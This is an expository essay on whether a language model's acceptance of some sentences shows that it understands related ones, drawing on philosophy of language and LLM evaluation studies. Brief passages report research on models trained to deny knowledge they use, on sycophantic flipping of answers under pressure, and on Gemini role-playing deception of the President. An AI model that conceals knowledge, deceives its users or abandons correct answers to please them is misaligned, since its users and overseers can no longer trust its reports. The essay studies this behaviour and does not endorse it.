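# Inferring what a language model understands from the related sentences it accepts

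## The question, the argument and the terms

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how writing continues, then trained further to answer questions. People who use one judge what it understands from a few of its answers. Someone who has watched a model get the capitals of Europe right, for example, will assume that it knows what a capital is and could make sense of a sentence about capitals that it has not yet been given. Whether the evidence supports that assumption depends on how the new sentence relates to the ones it has already answered correctly, and on what "understands" means.

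Suppose a model accepts two sentences, "Vienna is the capital of Austria" and "Austria is in Europe". A model *assents* to a sentence when it accepts it as true, which it can do by answering yes, asserting the sentence, or giving it a high probability when asked. The two sentences about Austria are *evidence sentences* because observers have seen the model accept them. A *target sentence* is one that observers have never seen the model accept and that it may or may not understand. What can observers infer about the model's understanding of a target sentence from its assent to the evidence sentences?

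Understanding a sentence means grasping what it says, whether or not one thinks it is true. Believing it means taking what it says to be true, in a way that guides further answers and actions. A model can therefore understand a sentence it rejects, just as a person who hears that Austria is the capital of Vienna knows this is wrong because they understand it. So if a model answers "no" to a target sentence, that is not evidence against its understanding the sentence, and may be evidence for it.

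### Four kinds of target

Two features of a target affect the inference. The first is entailment, or whether the target must be true if the evidence sentences are all true. The second is vocabulary, or whether the target uses only words found in the evidence sentences. Combining them gives four cases.

| | Only the words of the evidence | New words |
|---|---|---|
| **Entailed** | The capital of Austria is in Europe | Vienna is the capital of Austria or ytterbium is paramagnetic |
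| **Not entailed** | Austria is the capital of Vienna | Ytterbium is paramagnetic |

"The capital of Austria is in Europe" follows from the evidence, given that a country's capital lies inside the country, which is part of the ordinary meaning of "capital". The "or" sentence follows because such a sentence is true whenever either half is true, so "Vienna is the capital of Austria" entails it whatever comes after the "or". The evidence contains no chemistry, and neither the word "ytterbium" (a rare-earth metal) nor the word "paramagnetic" (weakly attracted by a magnet) appears in it.

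"Austria is the capital of Vienna" only rearranges the words of the first evidence sentence. It is false, but any English speaker understands it. "Ytterbium is paramagnetic" has no such link to the evidence. A model may understand it too, but the question is whether the model's statements about Austria give any reason to think so.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the inference runs as follows.

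1. The model's outputs are assents to the evidence sentences.
2. Whoever assents to the evidence sentences in this way understands them.
3. The target is so related to the evidence sentences that whoever understands them understands it.

Therefore the model understands the target.

On a strict reading, the premises guarantee the conclusion. Premises 2 and 3 are then general claims, and a single possible speaker who assents without understanding, or who understands the evidence and not the target, refutes them. On a probabilistic reading, the premises hold for the most part and the observed outputs raise the probability of the conclusion. Write O for the outputs, A for their being genuine assents, E for understanding the evidence sentences and T for understanding the target. Then

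P(T | O) ≥ P(A | O) × P(E | A, O) × P(T | E, A, O).

If each factor were, for illustration, 0.9, the conclusion would have a probability of at least 0.73. The probability could be higher because the model might understand the target in some other way.

The probabilistic reading is easier to satisfy, because raising a probability from 1% to 2% still counts as raising it. It is too easy in one respect, because two fluent answers about Austria suggest that the system is a large model trained on text of every kind, which probably covered ytterbium too. That is a good reason to expect the system to understand the fourth target, but it comes from background knowledge about such systems, not from any relation between the sentences. To test premise 3, we have to hold that background knowledge fixed and ask what the evidence sentences add.

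Schools can rely on exams because a person's answers to a few questions are usually a good guide to how they would answer many others. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for concepts, though they don't address sentences. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every relevant string of text into valid and invalid uses, with f\* as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore choose a small "keystone" set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f\* on the set agrees with it everywhere. The same set may not work for a machine that can misunderstand the concept in other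 ways. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, however, the models failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example of it and 40% of those that required editing one. Much stronger models have since replaced these seven, so the rates are out of date, but they don't affect the logical point that what we can infer from a few right answers depends on which wrong interpretations the system might plausibly have.

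### How a model answers, and how to record its assent

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain without mathematics how a language model produces text. The program cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's numbers, so that "capital" next to "Austria" ends up with different numbers from "capital" next to "investment". The program then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The settings for these calculations come from training, first on predicting the next token in up to trillions of words, then on examples of good conversation and on human rankings of replies.

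A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes between the input words and the output words, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Researchers can inspect them, for instance with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to detect a property such as truth. An observer without access to the activations has only the model's outputs, and must decide which of them to count as assent.

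The cheapest method is a yes/no question: "Is Vienna the capital of Austria?" Its weakness is that a model may lean towards one of the two words whatever the question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measure the lean by asking about the same action twice, once whether it was wrong and once whether it was acceptable. A consistent responder says yes to exactly one. They define the bias as

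β = P(yes | asks "wrong") + P(yes | asks "acceptable") − 1,

which is 0 for a consistent responder, 1 for a model that always says yes and −1 for one that always says no. In their experiments, pushback from a user shifted the answers towards "no", so even the size of the bias depends on the conversation. For Vienna the precaution is simple enough: ask also whether it is false that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

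A free assertion is one the model makes without having to choose between two words, as when it is asked "What is the capital of Austria?" But a model does not assert every sentence it writes. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, take from the philosopher G. E. Moore the point that to assert something is to represent oneself as believing it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd as a statement, though both halves could be true, but it stops sounding absurd if the speaker is reading the first half off a worksheet. Zheng and colleagues gave such sentences to 12 models. Changing the speaker from asserting to reading aloud raised the models' acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 40 without it. For an ordinary sentence, the same change made a difference of 6 and 15 points, respectively. So models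 mostly register the distinction in other speakers. An observer has to apply it to the models' own sentences, because a model that writes "Austria is in Europe" in a translation, or as a character's line in a story, is not assenting to it.

The third method reads a probability, either a number that the model states or one that it computes for certain tokens, which are bits of text. The computed number is the hardest to interpret, although it looks the most direct. Keeling and Street object in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that output probabilities belong to tokens, whereas confidence concerns what a sentence means. *RankAlign* (2025) gives an example. The small model Gemma-2-2B favoured "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals. But "mammal" ranked low as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", at 554th among the examples tested. An obvious explanation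 is that people who write those words nearly always go on with "dog". The low probability would then reflect how people write more than whether the model takes poodles to be mammals.

The methods therefore often disagree. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that asking models about sentences gave different results from reading the probabilities directly, and that the two diverged more as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. The gap between yes/no answers and free assertions persists in much newer systems. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers continued training with a changed answer, the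 models produced the new answer but confirmed both. Among commercial systems, GPT 5.4 produced the right score for only half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013, but when the question supplied a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

Assent is still a usable notion despite these problems. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for the same judgement in 16 ways, as stated probabilities, ratings and decisions. A single inferred number predicted the responses well for the most capable models, but not for weaker ones. It is therefore sensible to record assent by more than one method and to trust premise 1 most where the methods agree.

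### Why not simply ask about the target?

An observer who wants to know whether a model understands "The capital of Austria is in Europe" could ask it about that sentence directly, and often should. But the answer only makes the target one more evidence sentence, and the observer still needs premise 2 to infer understanding from it. For some targets, asking is also impossible or uninformative.

The first difficulty is that a speaker can form infinitely many sentences from known words (for example, by repeatedly joining sentences with "or"), but any list of questions is finite.

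A model's answers can also change with the wording of a question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. Average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, but for up to 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the verdict on the majority of the rephrasings. Up to 47% of the sets of rephrasings drew conflicting answers. The 13 models were mostly small or old, but newer models also change their answers under pressure. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven frontier models read arguments against their own answers to examination questions and changed the answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model. The differences between models are as informative as the size of the changes.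 When Huang and Zhang had a user state a contrary opinion on a moral question, GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted by 38 percentage points and Claude Opus 5's did not change.

Training can also teach a model to deny what it knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained a model to give answers that suited a user of a particular sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. The model's other answers depend on that fact, but they often look so ordinary that an observer would find it hard to discover the secret from them alone. Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere, and the Chinese models refused more often and gave more inaccurate answers. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not establish regulation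 as the cause. Whatever the cause, a refusal is poor evidence that the model failed to understand the question.

Lastly, people cannot check some answers. *UQ* (2025) tests models on questions that nobody has solved, so other models and human reviewers have to judge the replies. In one comparison, only one of the tested models had produced a correct answer, and it had produced just one. On that model's replies, the automatic and human judges agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, which corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). People who cannot tell whether an answer is good cannot use its quality to judge whether the model understood the question.

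### Three views of what understanding is

So far this report has used "grasping what a sentence says" in place of a theory of understanding. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) separates two questions that people tend to confuse: what understanding is, and how anyone could find out whether a system has it. The paper sketches three families of views on the first question.

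According to internalism, understanding a sentence means calling up the right internal structures in response to it. A model understands "Austria is the capital of Vienna" if it combines representations of Austria and Vienna into a structure in which their roles are swapped. According to referentialism, the model must be able to know the sentence's truth conditions, which are roughly that a city called Vienna had Austria as its seat of government. According to pragmatism, the model understands the sentence if it is disposed to use it properly, which here would include denying it, drawing the right conclusions from it, and recognizing when someone uses it as a joke. Pragmatism requires no particular internal structures and does not treat truth and reference as basic.

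The choice changes what the three-premise argument has to show. For a pragmatist, the argument is an ordinary induction from some of a system's behaviour to the rest, so the observer needs only good grounds for thinking that the answers so far reflect a reliable disposition. But people rarely agree on which behaviour to demand. Bommasani and colleagues note that programs have passed versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, yet hardly anyone concluded that the programs were intelligent. They suggest that those who were unconvinced may have had one of the other two views in mind.

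On those views, behaviour is imperfect evidence in both directions. A crude system can pass any test because every test has gaps, and a system with the right structure may fail to show it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that anyone who holds either view needs to study the model's internal workings too. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, draws a similar threefold division and argues that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding and that a sufficiently human-like internal representation is enough for it. His example is a person who unthinkingly blurts out the right answer without having understood the question. On his view, a model could likewise give many right answers about Vienna without understanding the questions. A pragmatist would reply that if the model would also correctly answer all the questions nobody has asked, there is nothing it has failed to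 understand.

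## Whether assent shows understanding

Premise 2 of the argument is that whoever accepts the evidence sentences understands them. Philosophers have argued more about the converse, whether anyone who understands certain sentences must accept them. If that were so, a single "no" to one of those sentences would prove that a model had not understood it.

### Refusing a sentence one understands

In 1956 the philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson imagined a man making two claims about his neighbour's three-year-old. If he says that the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we disbelieve him, but we would believe him if the child explained it to us. If he says that the child is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, nothing the child did could convince us. Grice and Strawson concluded that such a man does not know what some of his words mean.

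In its strictest form, which Timothy Williamson stated in 2007, this view holds that, necessarily, anyone who understands "Every vixen is a female fox" assents to it. Williamson rejects the view, and *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* (Wikforss, 2010) explains that he argues against it by counterexample. He imagines two speakers who do not accept even "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter believes that "Every F is a G" implies that at least one F exists. Spending too much time on the internet has also led him to believe that there are no vixens, so he doubts that every vixen is a vixen. Stephen thinks that "vixen" is vague and that sentences containing vague words can be neither true nor false, so he doesn't accept the sentence either. Both men otherwise use English as their neighbours do.

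The University of Notre Dame course notes *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) also reproduce a real case from Williamson's book. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to accept both "If a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan it will be Anderson" and "A Republican will win". Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "If A then B" and "A" to "B", then gives "If it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson". They had no reason to accept that, since Carter was running second. The logician Vann McGee published this as a counterexample to modus ponens. Most logicians still accept the rule, but it would be absurd to tell McGee, an expert on conditionals, that he does not understand the word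 "if".

A defender of the strict thesis might reply that Peter is disposed to accept the sentence but that his theory blocks the disposition. But Peter may have no such disposition, since perhaps no argument would ever persuade him. The defender could then place the disposition below conscious thought, in whatever mechanisms do the reasoning. According to the University of Notre Dame notes, the link between understanding and assent would then depend on how human minds happen to work, whereas the thesis was about every possible speaker. This matters for language models because we can't assume they reason with the same mechanisms as humans.

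Wikforss accepts that no single sentence is a test of understanding, but she points out that each of Williamson's counterexamples includes a story that explains why the speaker rejects the sentence. Without such a story, hardly anyone would call a speaker competent who denied that vixens are female foxes, questioned the related inferences too, and never gave a reason. Williamson says that a background of agreement only makes a speaker easier to follow and is not a condition of understanding. Wikforss answers that if this were right, a speaker could be unorthodox about everything and still understand. She thinks understanding a word is linked to having a reasonable *set* of beliefs that involve it, and that many different sets will do. Someone who claims to drink orangutans for breakfast may work in a zoo with strange customs, or may have paid a quack for "orangutan juice". If no such explanation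 emerges, the speaker probably means orange juice.

Williamson's own account is that a speaker understands a word by taking part fluently enough in a community's practice of using it. This would support the claim that a fluent chatbot understands, but Wikforss doubts that the account explains anything, because causal contact with a community amounts to understanding its language only if the contact is communication, and communication already requires understanding.

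Others have tried to keep understanding more closely tied to particular sentences. In *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, Rattan and Wikforss explore a link that holds only for *full* understanding. On this view, a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has the concept of arthritis but understands it incompletely, since arthritis affects only joints. Williamson objects that McGee is an expert, not a layman with an incomplete understanding. Rattan and Wikforss reply that even experts can understand incompletely, and that deep disagreement and critical reflection can reveal this. Wikforss rejects that move in her own paper, and her holistic version seems safer because it doesn't have to explain what full understanding adds.

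Warren (2021), in *Defending Understanding-Assent Links*, thinks that such retreats are unnecessary and that Williamson's arguments can be answered sentence by sentence. He cites W. V. Quine's argument about translation, which suggests that when people seem to reject an elementary law of logic, we should conclude that they mean something different by the logical words. Peter would then mean something different by "every" than we do. But Peter may insist that he means the ordinary English word, and his friends will use it to report his opinions. Jingzhi Chen instead requires assent to the social rule behind the sentence. Peter may doubt that every vixen is a female fox as long as he accepts the rule that English speakers are to accept that sentence. This condition is sensible for people, but it would be a weak test for a language model, which could report the rule without following it.

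Most of these positions imply that someone studying a model should look at its other answers. Suppose a model denies that Vienna is in Europe. If it also puts Austria next to New Zealand, it has probably mixed up Austria and Australia, and it understands the sentence well enough. If no consistent mistake explains its other answers about cities and continents, the denial is evidence that it doesn't understand the sentence. The explanation has to be based on answers collected separately, because a model can write a justification for almost any reply when asked.

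Williamson's cases also don't refute the probabilistic reading of the argument, because people like Peter and Stephen are rare. Suppose that 99% of speakers who understand "Every vixen is a vixen" accept it, and that a system with no understanding says yes half the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, which is strong evidence against understanding, though not proof. If a model that understands the sentence would still refuse it 10% of the time, because it is biased towards "no" or has learned to avoid the topic, the factor is only one fifth.

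### Accepting a sentence one does not understand

With the same numbers, *accepting* the sentence multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.5, or about two. It is easy to say "yes" without understanding, and people often do. A child can recite a Latin prayer, a pupil can memorize a definition for a test, and at the extreme a machine could look up every reply in a stored table.

People also defer to others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a woman, Sita, who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. She can repeat the remark, and even believe that it is true, without knowing what it means. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of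 arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano, but when she repeats the claim she still says something about him, which is false because Gödel proved it. Lucy's assent is sincere, but it is poor evidence that she would understand much of what other sentences say about Peano.

A language model might likewise have memorized a definition without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this problem, which they call "potemkin understanding" after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. A model has it when it passes a keystone set but still misunderstands the concept. The researchers asked each model to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They then set three kinds of task. In classification, the model decided whether an example was a genuine instance of the concept. In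 generation, it produced an instance under constraints, such as a game with a given number of players. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples for classification, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

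In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not rhyme. A person might get the scheme wrong but would be unlikely to combine those three responses.

Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for such conflicts directly. To measure incoherence, they had a model produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its output was an instance. In another test, which was automatic, they took general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write five related questions for each, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also had it grade deliberately faulty answers to check that it did not approve everything. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the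 answer wrong.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Incoherence | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
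| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The generation and editing columns give the share of tasks that a model failed after defining the concept correctly. The other three columns use a scale on which 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, so the overall classification score of 0.55 means the models misjudged about 28% of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report incoherence from 0.02 to 0.64 (the lowest figure for a whole model is 0.03). They also tried a stricter keystone set, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

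These results make it hard to treat a correct definition as proof of understanding, but it is less clear that they show a *lack* of understanding. In *Going Whole Hog*, which defends the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against the performance-existence fallacy, which takes poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that humans are mindless because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago. The Potemkin study makes a narrower claim, about particular concepts, but a similar warning applies, since someone can know exactly what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write a bad one. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that their tasks were too hard with examples of errors that no person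 who understood the concept would make. These examples are weaker evidence than a measured human failure rate on the same tasks would be.

The researchers call the automatic test's result a lower bound because they take any disagreement between a model's answer and its grade as a sign of a misunderstanding somewhere. But an arithmetic slip or a missing fact could also cause a disagreement. The test's results also don't match the incoherence scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are by far the most incoherent models in the table but are among the three best on the automatic test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash is coherent and comes last. If both measures tracked how well a model understands concepts, one would expect them to agree more closely.

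Opinion about newer systems is more favourable. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, citing their systematic generalization and multistep reasoning, though it denies them the understanding that comes with a body and continuous experience. The paper judges models' general abilities and doesn't repeat the Potemkin tests. For premise 2, a model's acceptance of a definition is much stronger evidence of understanding when the model has also sorted examples, produced its own and recognized them afterwards. This holds whatever the failure rates are.

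### Are the outputs assents at all?

All this assumes premise 1, that the outputs are assents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs mean anything. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Cases of ambiguity support the first premise. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would say that she has said something false, even though her listeners can see the cricket bat and easily find a true reading of her words. What she meant determines what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages and something must settle which one the speaker is using. The speaker's intentions need not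 be conscious. It is enough that she has an internal representation of bats, the animals, and that this representation explains why she said the sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model couldn't have such an implicit intention. They say that it cuts text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and that it represents "bat" with the same numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. They add that it learns only to predict tokens, and that the same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so it has no way of telling that its data are language. The claim about "bat" is the weakest of these, because the numbers are the same only when the word enters the network, before attention adjusts them to the context. On their own account, an implicit intention amounts to a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, so whether a model has one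 seems to be a question for experiments on its activations.

Their better argument is about a community that writes exactly the sentences we write but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours. So its outputs depend on patterns in the text, not on what the text means.

Philosophers who think that a word's meaning depends on its history can accept this and draw a different conclusion. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model, like Lucy, picks up words that already have a history of meaningful use, and that this history gives "Peano" its reference. The two models in the thought experiment would then mean different things by the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name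 "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. They compare the meaning we find in a model's output to the meaning we find in an ant's trail that happens to look like a sentence. This "ersatz meaning" rests on our pretending that a competent speaker produced the words, but we can still learn true things about bats from it.

Even if the outputs have meaning, that is not enough for premise 1. A weather station's printout can mean that it is raining without the station accepting that it is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory that words have meaning when they do their job by mapping onto the world. Grindrod thinks that models exploit such a mapping. But the theory doesn't settle whether they do so intentionally, so it gives no reason to credit them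 with mental states.

Cappelen and Dever treat everyday observations of ChatGPT as data. For example, when someone asks it what the capital of France is, they hold that we observe it understanding the question and answering it. They then assume that mental capacities form a network, so that a system that answers questions also has the understanding and beliefs that answering involves, and conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They reject the suggestion that people who say "ChatGPT understands questions" are speaking loosely or pretending. They also reject the common reply that a model is "just" autocomplete, since Michael Jordan is a basketball player but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. To justify that word, a sceptic would have to show that predicting text explains everything the system does without any understanding, and Cappelen and Dever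 think that nobody knows how to show this.

That is a good answer to people whose only objection is the training method, but it doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who add a premise about what meaning requires. The observation can't decide between the two sides, because both expect a user who asks for the capital of France to see "Paris" and to find it natural to say that ChatGPT answered. Cappelen and Dever's opponents can also reject the network assumption and hold that a system might answer questions, in a thin sense, without believing anything. The argument does support the conditional conclusion that if "ChatGPT answered my question" is literally true, premise 1 is probably true as well. Someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument should give premise 1 a probability near zero, and the three-premise argument then provides no support for its conclusion.

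Experiments can at least show whether models grasp what asserting involves. Zheng and colleagues tested Moore's paradox with 200 plain statements such as "The side gate is closed". A fictional speaker, Robin, made each statement and added either "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, plus Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether her remark made sense, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Except for Haiku with reasoning, they ranked the remarks as people do, with "that's okay" the most sensible, the outright contradiction the least, and Moore's sentence in between. Rewording Moore's sentence generally did not make it more acceptable, but having Robin read the first half aloud did. The same setting had less effect when she said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" without reading any of it,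 as acceptance fell by 4 percentage points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models worked these verdicts out by thinking about the speaker. In one set of prompts, a model rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each of 12 situations. In another, it heard what she said and rated how likely each situation was. The two sets of ratings should fit together by Bayes' rule,

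L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s),

where s is a situation, u is a remark, S is the model's idea of the speaker and L is its judgement as a listener. A remark that Robin would never make in some situation cannot be evidence that she is in it. Now suppose that Robin has seen the engineers' proof that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would say "The walkway is not safe" and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when they heard the second remark, they took her to be in just that situation. Depending on the model family, this kind of mismatch affected 2% to 34% of the situations in which a model's own Robin would never make the remark, and 27% to 58% when the models reasoned first. In more than 89% of their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name.

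Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. This is close to the Potemkin pattern, since the models, which date from 2026, recognize the rule but don't consistently apply it. Most of them were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. The study also concerns Robin's assertions, and a system could understand what people do when they assert something without ever asserting anything itself. Small children, for their part, make assertions without being able to explain the requirements.

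### Which of two contradictory answers counts

Even if models do assent, they sometimes assent to both a sentence and its denial. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this is harder to interpret in a model than in a person or an animal. They take the practical view that a system believes something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. Anyone who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can make a reasonable guess at the third. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can tell from its behaviour whether it believes that there is food on the table. With a language model, we are unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs, and a model that only converses performs no actions apart from its statements. When those statements conflict, we can't check them against its other actions,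 as we could with a person.

The context may also have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this so persistently that they think its belief about which model it was had changed. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In another test, Gemini was told to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured him that the facility was secure and narrated its own ramrod posture in the style of a thriller. When asked to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to being Gemini. So when a model contradicts an earlier answer, it may be lying, playing a role or sincerely reporting a changed belief.

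Some contradictions don't show a lack of understanding. If a model names Vienna as Austria's capital in one conversation and Graz in another, we can't be sure what it believes, but it may have understood the question both times. If it writes a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one, there is more reason to doubt its understanding, because the conflict is over what the term applies to. In either case, one more yes/no question won't settle which answer to use as an evidence sentence. Smith and colleagues suggest turning to models that take actions, such as those that write and run software, although they caution that it can be just as hard to say why a model acted as it did. If a travel-booking model says that Vienna is Austria's capital and then books a client with an appointment "in the Austrian capital" on a flight there, the booking is better evidence of what the model believes than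 a second conversation could provide.

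## Inferring understanding from entailed sentences

Premise 3 of the argument is that the target is related to the evidence sentences in such a way that anyone who understands them also understands the target. Entailment is an obvious candidate for this relation. It is hard to imagine someone who understood "Vienna is the capital of Austria" and "Austria is in Europe" but did not understand "The capital of Austria is in Europe", which follows from them.

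### Meaning as inferential role

On one family of theories, a sentence's meaning is at least partly its *inferential role*, the pattern of inferences it takes part in as premise and as conclusion. The philosopher Ned Block defends a version called conceptual role semantics. According to *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997), a representation's meaning is its role in a thinker's perception, thought and decisions, including the effects it would have had in situations that never arose. In one of Block's examples, someone understands "and" if they are ready to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer p from "p and q". In another, physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems with them, because the terms have no definitions in familiar words.

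Robert Brandom's version ties meaning to the inferences that speakers of a language ought to accept, whether or not they actually draw them. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend it for language models, partly because it doesn't start from a speaker's intentions. It could therefore avoid Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that models have no intentions to give their words meaning. Arai and Tsugawa admit that Brandom's theory fits awkwardly with the numerical processing inside a model. It is also less useful for prediction, since a speaker who ought to accept a sentence may not do so.

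Blouw and Eliasmith (2018), in *Using Neural Networks to Generate Inferential Roles for Natural Language*, hold that understanding a sentence is mainly the ability to draw inferences from it. Someone who understands "The dancers parade down the street" can tell that the dancers are outside, that they are moving and that they probably have an audience. Prediction is central to this view. If we say that a person understands the sentence, we predict that they will answer "outside" when asked where the dancers are.

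If this is right, premise 3 seems to hold for entailed targets. A model that understands the evidence sentences is ready to infer what follows from them, including the target, and it could hardly infer a sentence that meant nothing to it. But this reasoning works only if the inference to the target is part of the meaning of the evidence. The inference from "Vienna is the capital of Austria" to "Vienna is in Austria" is, if any inference is, because someone who couldn't make it would have a poor grasp of the word "capital". It is much less clear how many other inferences qualify.

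### Which inferences count

Suppose that all the inferences a sentence supports contribute to its meaning, a view called meaning holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* quotes an early statement of it by Carl Hempel, who wrote in 1950 that a statement's meaning is reflected in all its logical relationships to all other statements. But people who disagree about anything draw different inferences, so on this view no two of them would mean the same thing by what they say. Holism also makes it hard to explain how someone changes her mind. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, imagines someone who accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. Rejecting the sentence changes what she infers from it, and so changes its meaning, which means that what she now rejects is not what she used to accept. If holism were applied to a language model,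 one odd answer about Austria would change the meaning of everything else the model writes, and we could learn little from its correct answers about what it understands.

If only some inferences count, we need a way to tell which ones. The traditional answer is the *analytic* ones, which are valid because of what the words mean, such as the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Quine argued that no principled line separates these from inferences that depend on how the world is. Fodor and Lepore's *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* explains how this is supposed to lead to holism.

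1. An expression's inferences make up its meaning, at least in part.
2. No principled distinction separates the inferences that make up its meaning from those that do not.

Therefore all of an expression's inferences make up its meaning.

Fodor and Lepore don't endorse this argument, because it is a slippery slope. Block compares it to baldness. There is no principled number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald.

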